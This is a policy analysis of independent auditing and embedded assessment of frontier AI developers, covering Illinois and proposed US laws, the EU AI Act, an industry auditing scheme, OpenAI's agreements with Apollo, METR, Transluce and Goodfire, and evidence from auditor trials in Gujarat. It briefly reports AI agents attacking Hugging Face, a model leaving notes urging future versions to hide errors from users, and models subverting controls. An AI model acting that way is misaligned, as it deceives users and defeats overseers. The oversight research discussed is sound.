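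The 2014 amendment added reviews in which all member states examine the same technical subject, at least every six years. The first, in 2017, covered reactor ageing. Since every state answers the same questions at the same time, the others can easily see when one has fallen behind. AI institutes could review a shared subject in the same way, such as how they protect the confidential information developers give them.

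### What the law requires of AI developers

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

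The Act covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and the audit duty applies to those with annual revenues above $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, so a company can't avoid it by moving to another state or country. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it rules out private lawsuits.

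Under the Illinois Act, the developer picks the auditor, subject to rules on competence and conflicts of interest, and the auditor's report must be published, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Much of the audit checks whether the company follows the safety framework it wrote for itself. The Act prescribes the subjects the framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, but a company could still set itself easy targets and pass, as it could under the White House Accord.

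Neither California nor New York required independent audits in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Two California bills, described here in their 2025 versions, concern the people who would carry out such audits. SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that obtained certification would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Both bills would have let developers choose their own reviewers, and neither would have forced them to accept a review.

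In the European Union, the European Commission can choose who reviews a developer's model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, and if these aren't enough to judge whether a company complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks to the public. The company must give access, which may include the source code, and the results go to the Commission. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act sets no timetable for these evaluations, so a developer may never face one.

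The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require a developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, to have an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would also send the full text to a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department.

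Developers that had spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would face a more demanding review. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the under secretary. Its reviewers would judge whether the company followed its rules, and also whether its framework and practice were good enough. The bill defines "good enough" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Reviewers would find this very hard to calculate, because nobody can measure the benefits or the risks with much confidence.

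These reviewers would report at least every six months to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would therefore have no formal opportunity to argue for softer wording before the government saw the report. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the recommendations, and the reviewers would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would publish a redacted version, and federal and state attorneys general could ask the under secretary to check whether it had removed too much.

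Under the bill, a developer that broke the rules on verification could also be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If the reviewers found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The reviewers would have a reason to be strict with the developer paying them, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved unsafe, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

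Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*, lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In November, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only less strict state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

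Democrats will then control both houses. Senator Maria Cantwell, who has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and could do so again, has called for independent audits before developers release their most capable models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. But President Trump remains in office, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

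### Objections and replies

Critics of compulsory review worry that hosts will prepare for the test instead of improving. A government that knows the date of its evaluation more than a year ahead can hurry a law through parliament, and FATF counts any law in force by the end of the visit. A company that is reviewed every year can tidy its records just beforehand. FATF's separate rating for effectiveness partly addresses the problem, because a month-old law will have produced no convictions. Reviews at short notice also help. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. Neither remedy restores the openness that supporters of review by invitation value.

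Ratings create a different problem, because governments have something to gain from them. The members that adopt a FATF report include the host's allies, rivals and trading partners, and each knows that it will be reviewed too. Some may be lenient with a friend, or with everyone. FATF guards against this with a published method, outside reviewers and a rule that the plenary can change a draft only by consensus. As far as possible, the secretariat staff who worked on a report should also not help choose which disputes are discussed.

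These defences can't guarantee equal treatment. *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism*, an older review prepared for the IMF's executive directors, found that the quality and consistency of reports varied widely, both between assessment bodies and within the same one, though most reports were of medium or high quality on the main points. The review doesn't show that politics caused the variation, but a country that gets a low grade from a weak report has a legitimate complaint either way. An AI scheme could avoid some of these complaints by publishing findings without grades for the first few years, while reviewers learned to apply a new standard consistently, but this would put less pressure on hosts.

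Compulsory review is also a heavy burden on small hosts. A FATF evaluation requires months of submissions, translated laws and officials available for two weeks of meetings, and a small country may have only a handful of people who understand the subject. FATF has revised its public listing to focus on the countries that pose the greatest risk and to support those with low capacity. Laws for AI developers can exempt small companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one supporter of the FRONTIER Act says the bill's spending thresholds let smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

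Large developers object as well. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of the bill. A related worry is that a law will freeze today's methods in place. In reply, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours licensed reviewers because they can change their methods as the models change, without waiting for Congress to rewrite a technical standard.

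The hardest objection is that no treaty obliges a government to let foreigners review its AI institute, and in September 2026 the White House interrupted even voluntary testing by the British. FATF has no founding treaty either, but its members made a political commitment, and countries outside it cooperate because a bad listing can make it harder to do business with foreign banks. Governments with large markets or supplies of advanced chips could similarly require AI review as a condition of access. It is hard to see who could put such pressure on the United States, though, since it is a powerful member of FATF and home to many of the leading AI developers.

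Even a treaty would not settle what happens when a state refuses. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, supports an international body that could inspect large data centres and audit AI systems. He notes that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran's nuclear programme, yet Iran was bombed anyway. He also expects some facts to be much harder to check than others. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres but might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of 24 IAEA nuclear safeguards tools for possible use in AI.

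A national parliament could copy the European nuclear directive without waiting for a treaty, and require its AI institute to invite foreign reviewers at fixed intervals. The institute would then have to hold each review even if its director did not want it.

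## The case for outside assessors who control their own findings

A law can force a developer to accept a review, but the developer may still choose the reviewers, decide what they see and edit what they publish. Supporters of independent assessors therefore argue that outsiders can rely on a report only if the assessors choose their own methods, see evidence that the developer keeps private, and can publish without the developer's consent.

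A developer that sets the methods can steer reviewers towards tests it expects to pass. Reviewers who see only public material have to rely on the developer's claims for everything else. And if the developer has to approve the report, readers can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

An invented example shows how much it matters that reviewers control their own findings. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious flaw in their monitoring, and reviewers find it in 15 of them. If the reviewers publish freely, 85 developers get a clean report, and 5 of those reports, or about 6 percent, are wrong. If hosts can delete bad findings, all 100 get a clean report, and 20 percent of the reports are wrong. A reader who already knew that one developer in five had a flaw learns nothing from these reports. A host that can only block a whole report does less damage if people know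 the review took place, because they can ask why no report appeared.

This is why evaluators who accept some redactions still want the right to tell readers about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated at the top that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June had stricter terms. METR (2026) disclosed in the opening lines that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. The disclosure was useful, but readers still couldn't know what METR would have written without the approval step.

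Assessors who control their own report also need enough access to make it useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside testers may come too late if they receive only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which evaluates whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that a model could escape control or tamper with its successor while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. According to Apollo, tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

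OpenAI's own findings support this. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. An outsider without the training records would have had to wait for OpenAI to publish this, as it did.

### A scheme for auditing the whole company

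*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such reviews could work across the industry. Private auditors, commercial or nonprofit, would verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They would also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. The paper favours private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed.

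The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse of a system, for example to carry out a cyberattack; system behavior that nobody intended; theft of a model or its users' data; and social harms, such as addiction to AI. For each kind, the auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They could therefore fail a company that followed its own policy exactly, which is harder to do under the Illinois law or the White House Accord.

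Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation because a test of one part can mislead. For example, a filter might block every dangerous request in a test, while staff use an internal version of the model without the filter. Auditors would therefore examine software, computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions. A single audit could cover less, as long as the audits together left no gaps.

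The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1, the lowest, matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

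According to the paper, nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the two highest levels. Checking a document the company hands over is much easier than showing that the company has no others. For now, even an auditor with good access has to trust the host to some degree.

Auditors would interview staff and examine the inside of models, training processes, and records of governance and how the company divides its computing power. How much they saw would depend on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, though auditors would need a way to check the summary.

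An AI developer can change its systems within days, so a report can soon be out of date. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stopped being true. For instance, a finding that a monitor covered all of a company's agents would lapse once the company moved some of them to a system without the monitor. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and return after a major release or a serious incident. Automated checks would track things that change daily, such as software settings.

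The scheme would protect auditors' independence in several ways. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their hosts. Another body would audit the auditors and could take away their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

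The auditors would not be entirely free to publish, however. The company could correct factual errors but not put undue pressure on the conclusions. The public might get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators received the full text. Brundage and colleagues accept these limits because they think many details of AI safety and security should stay confidential. The public would then depend on the auditors to explain how the omitted evidence affected their conclusions.

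The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and could gain from more demand for it. That possible gain is a reason for some caution about the claim that the industry needs many more auditors, but it matters less for the argument about access, which readers can judge for themselves.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for the industry to control the pace of development, with embedded assessors as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give independent assessors the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had recently alarmed people in the field.

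Anthropic turned to Accenture, its business partner. The auditing scheme would at least have required both companies to disclose this relationship alongside the assessment. Readers would also need to know who at Anthropic can reject an assessor, remove a passage from a report or delay its publication. Giving assessors broad access is of limited use to outsiders who can't learn what the assessors found.

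In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about AI development. Control over the report does not guarantee that the findings will carry weight, because an assessor can publish everything and the company can still ignore it.

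Apollo Research proposed a method in which an assessor tries to verify or disprove a developer's own safety claims and reports the result publicly. A day later, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applied the method to the danger that a model might subvert the systems meant to keep it, or its successors, under control. According to Apollo, a developer must be able to claim that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about it.

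Each claim requires different evidence. To check the first, an assessor would need training data and records of what the developer rewarded. Checking whether the model had attempted subversion in the company's everyday use would require logs of that use. Few outside testers have had access to both kinds of evidence. The method makes it hard for a developer to rely on vague assurances, but it could miss a danger that the developer's claims don't cover.

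### What OpenAI agreed with its assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give the four assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training).

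The table compares the tasks and access, drawing on the announcements and on quotations from them in thezvi and Mother Jones.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could subvert OpenAI's controls and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
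| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
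| Goodfire | Help to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors also have very different amounts of time. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. METR's task is narrow, but within the chosen training run it can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This is close to the freedom over methods that supporters of independent assessment want.

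According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing costs, on-site equipment and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This is reasonable because the assessors will handle valuable secrets. But OpenAI could also use this power to reject someone whose questions it disliked, unless it had to explain each refusal.

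Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. According to UA.News, Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it might make the company look bad.

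This restriction on motive is hard to enforce. A record that embarrasses OpenAI may also contain trade secrets, and Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's reasons for withholding it without seeing it. Publishing a list of refusals gives outsiders a rough check. Few people would worry if OpenAI refused one request out of thirty, but if it refused every request for the logs of a particular incident, outsiders would know to investigate that incident further.

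### What the assessors can publish

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the text before publication and can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full text goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to this oversight body.

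The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found that this model deceived its users, it could tell the committee but not the public. Apollo argues for embedding assessors partly because of the danger from models that a company uses before releasing them, so the ban hides from the public some of the evidence that only an insider could collect. The ban may protect OpenAI's commercial plans, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to act.

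Apollo will publish two reports, one about what training encouraged and the other about tests, internal use and the chances of detecting subversion. Each will give methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the agreement.

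These terms are better than those of a pilot last summer, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they worked on never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo and Transluce, by contrast, can now tell readers when missing material matters.

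Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well help OpenAI fix problems, as a good peer reviewer would, but an outsider has less reason to treat its work as an audit.

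### When an employee tells an assessor something

Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing. Otherwise, Apollo would have to find its own proof, perhaps a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

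There is a reasonable case for such a rule. The engineer may misremember the dates or not know that a second monitor was running, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. Good reviewers look for supporting evidence even without a rule, as the IAEA's nuclear teams do when they check an interview against documents and observation.

OpenAI also decides which records Apollo can see. In the example, a gap in the records would settle the matter only if those records fell within the agreed models and dates. If they didn't, OpenAI could keep a true statement out of the report by refusing to attest to it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and might become suspicious, but they wouldn't know what had gone wrong. The rule would be fairer if, whenever OpenAI refused to attest to a statement, it had to give Apollo the records needed to check it.

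OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would therefore have to accept that the company would hear about the contact. This would deter employees more than the liaison officer who attends a nuclear review team's daily meetings, because the company learns about the employee before any substantive conversation begins.

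Recent firings may make staff even more cautious. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, colleagues who heard about them have a reason to tell outsiders less.

### First phase or broken promise

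Critics compare these terms with what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff help reviewers find their blind spots. The Slack messages would also show what staff told one another before anyone knew an assessor was coming.

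The assessors don't claim to have employee-like access either. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to EconoTimes (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 4 December), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale fear they may be unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is also smaller than the one METR had proposed in October.

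The three former OpenAI researchers see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge, and they argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He wrote that he asked colleagues why such talks were necessary when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

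OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and deeper access to the alignment tests.

Employee-like access also carries risks for a company. CNA reports that AI developers worry assessors could take secrets to rivals, and METR has already worked with four competing developers. But this risk explains limits on copying and removing material better than it explains the lack of Slack access, since an assessor could read messages on a company device in a supervised room.

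OpenAI's account is plausible but incomplete. It made these agreements voluntarily, and Apollo and Transluce have disclosure rights that METR and Redwood lacked in the summer. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and offered something much narrower two months later. The second Transluce assessment should provide better evidence of OpenAI's intentions, though the two sides haven't settled the details.

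The prospect of a second assessment also gives OpenAI some influence over the first. Transluce will finish its pilot at about the time it needs OpenAI's agreement to the next one. It may write the same report regardless, and its refusal of payment removes one source of pressure. But it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if a clause guarantees its editorial control. Only a right of access that the host can't withdraw would remove that reason, so the case for independent assessors also supports mandatory review.

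### Who and what the teams represent

None of the four teams is international in the way that a nuclear review team is. Each comes from a single private organisation, and no secretariat recruits members from different states. Assessors may still come from several countries. But OpenAI's security screening will cover nationality only if OpenAI chooses to treat it as a risk, and Transluce's published terms don't say whether OpenAI will.

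The agreements also mainly cover models and the tools that test or monitor them. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI says the programme supports its White House Accord commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. Apollo's work on detection and METR's planned study of monitoring would cover some of those controls, but they would not show whether managers delay a release when a safety test goes badly.

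Transluce comes closest to reviewing the organisation, because it examines the quality of OpenAI's own testing. A model could pass every alignment test because staff had chosen easy ones, and Transluce might notice this when running another test on the model would not reveal it. Its second assessment is also supposed to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, so the assessors could ask whether a bad result had ever stopped a launch.

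## Who chooses and pays the reviewers

OpenAI chose all four of its embedded assessors. Under the Illinois audit law and the White House Accord, developers will also pick, and normally pay, their own auditors. The auditor then depends for income on the company whose faults it is supposed to report.

A reviewer who hopes the host will hire them again may favour the host without any agreement between them. If the reviewer can't decide whether a weakness is "serious" or "moderate", they know that the host would prefer "moderate" and that their contract is due for renewal, and they may choose "moderate" while believing it is fair. Bribery, in which a host pays a reviewer to write something both know to be false, is the crudest danger, but it requires an agreement that either could expose, and the money may leave a trail.

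An auditor known for leniency can attract other hosts, so forcing each host to change auditors every few years doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the same worry about AI in an interview with CNBC (2026). He said an auditor with an unfavourable report to publish has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

### The trial in Gujarat

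The best evidence on these incentives comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had safeguards much like those now proposed for AI auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row.

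The safeguards had not worked. Auditors and plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. At prices as low as 10,000 rupees, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

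- A lottery gave each plant an auditor, whom it had to use.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. The typical repeat visit came ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

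The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

The old system produced unreliable reports. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The repeat checks found 19 percent in that band and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, probably because it was cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to take a measurement.

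The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that could neither choose nor pay them, so the new system probably did not simply attract more honest firms. But it did not end the false reporting. Auditors placed 39 percent of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks.

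The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was lower than at the others by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

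Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad report might likewise change nothing, even if its reviewers are honest.

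### Why no single part can take the credit

The plants in the new system got the lottery, the central fund and the repeat checks together, and the bonus for accuracy began a year later for all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so the trial doesn't show whether the lottery would work on its own.

The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor assigned by lottery but paid the old fee would still have lost money by taking every measurement. If the fee had gone up but nobody had checked the work, the auditor could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. And if the plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency, which would have worked against the repeat checks.

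The trial offers weaker evidence on individual parts of the new system. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. The bonus may have caused this, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change at the new year could have contributed. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise check on their work there. Both results suggest that checking the reviewers matters, and most proposals for AI audits cover this less than conflicts of interest.

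Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial. Plants now pay a fixed price, and software assigns auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the regulator's officials can arrange for a friendly auditor. 3ie says it helped that industry, auditors and the regulator already agreed that the old system was failing. Duflo and colleagues caution that the effects might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

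Parts of an AI review would allow similar checks. A second team could rerun a sample of model tests, or recount how many of a company's agents its monitors cover. The developer would have to preserve the model version and the logs, because an AI system can change more in ten days than a factory chimney. Other findings, such as whether managers take safety warnings seriously, have no correct value to check against, so if two teams disagree, nobody can say which deserves the bonus. Paying reviewers for each problem they find would be worse, because they would fill their reports with trivial ones.

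### What makes a team stricter

Large companies often hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers, using the records of one of the world's largest firms conducting such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or less training in audit skills, when all its members were men, and when it included someone who had audited the same factory before.

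The finding about payment fits the Gujarat results, and it comes from a different industry and data from 66 countries. But the data are records of ordinary business, so the cause is less certain. A supplier that pays for its own audit may run a better factory, in which case the auditor would be right to report fewer violations. In Gujarat, random assignment and repeat checks dealt with this problem.

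The case for training and experience is easier to accept because managers told the researchers how they help. Experienced auditors, for instance, know how to detect that a factory uses child labour even when no children are there during the audit. Experience could also lead auditors to report less, since earlier research on government inspectors found that newcomers tend to cite everything, while veterans overlook violations they consider harmless. But the audit records suggest that, on balance, more experienced teams report more. An AI secretariat would therefore do well to train its reviewers in interviewing and handling evidence, even if they are already excellent engineers.

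Short and colleagues argue that reviewers who return to a site tend to look where they looked before, and may grow close to its managers. But an embedded assessor needs weeks to learn how an AI developer's systems work, so starting again each time seems wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields, such as financial auditing, an auditor might stay with a client for longer than a year. Keeping one veteran on an otherwise new team may not avoid the risks of familiarity, since factory teams with even one returning member reported fewer violations. The veteran could instead brief the new team for a day or two and then leave. Transluce will face this choice if its second assessment of OpenAI goes ahead, and it could send at least some people who did not take part in the first.

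### How AI evaluators pay their way

AI evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR is funded mainly by donations. It says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no payment for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This last rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

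Donations have made METR well funded for a small nonprofit. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. A well-funded evaluator can more easily turn down a developer's terms, but it still can't make the developer offer better ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

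Donors have their own interests. One may own shares in an AI company and prefer reassuring reports. Another may give because he thinks AI could end in catastrophe, and might lose interest in an evaluator that kept finding little wrong. METR publishes a list of supporters that includes foundations, technology entrepreneurs and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm, but the list doesn't show how much each gave or what shares they hold. If large donors declared their holdings in AI developers, readers could judge this risk.

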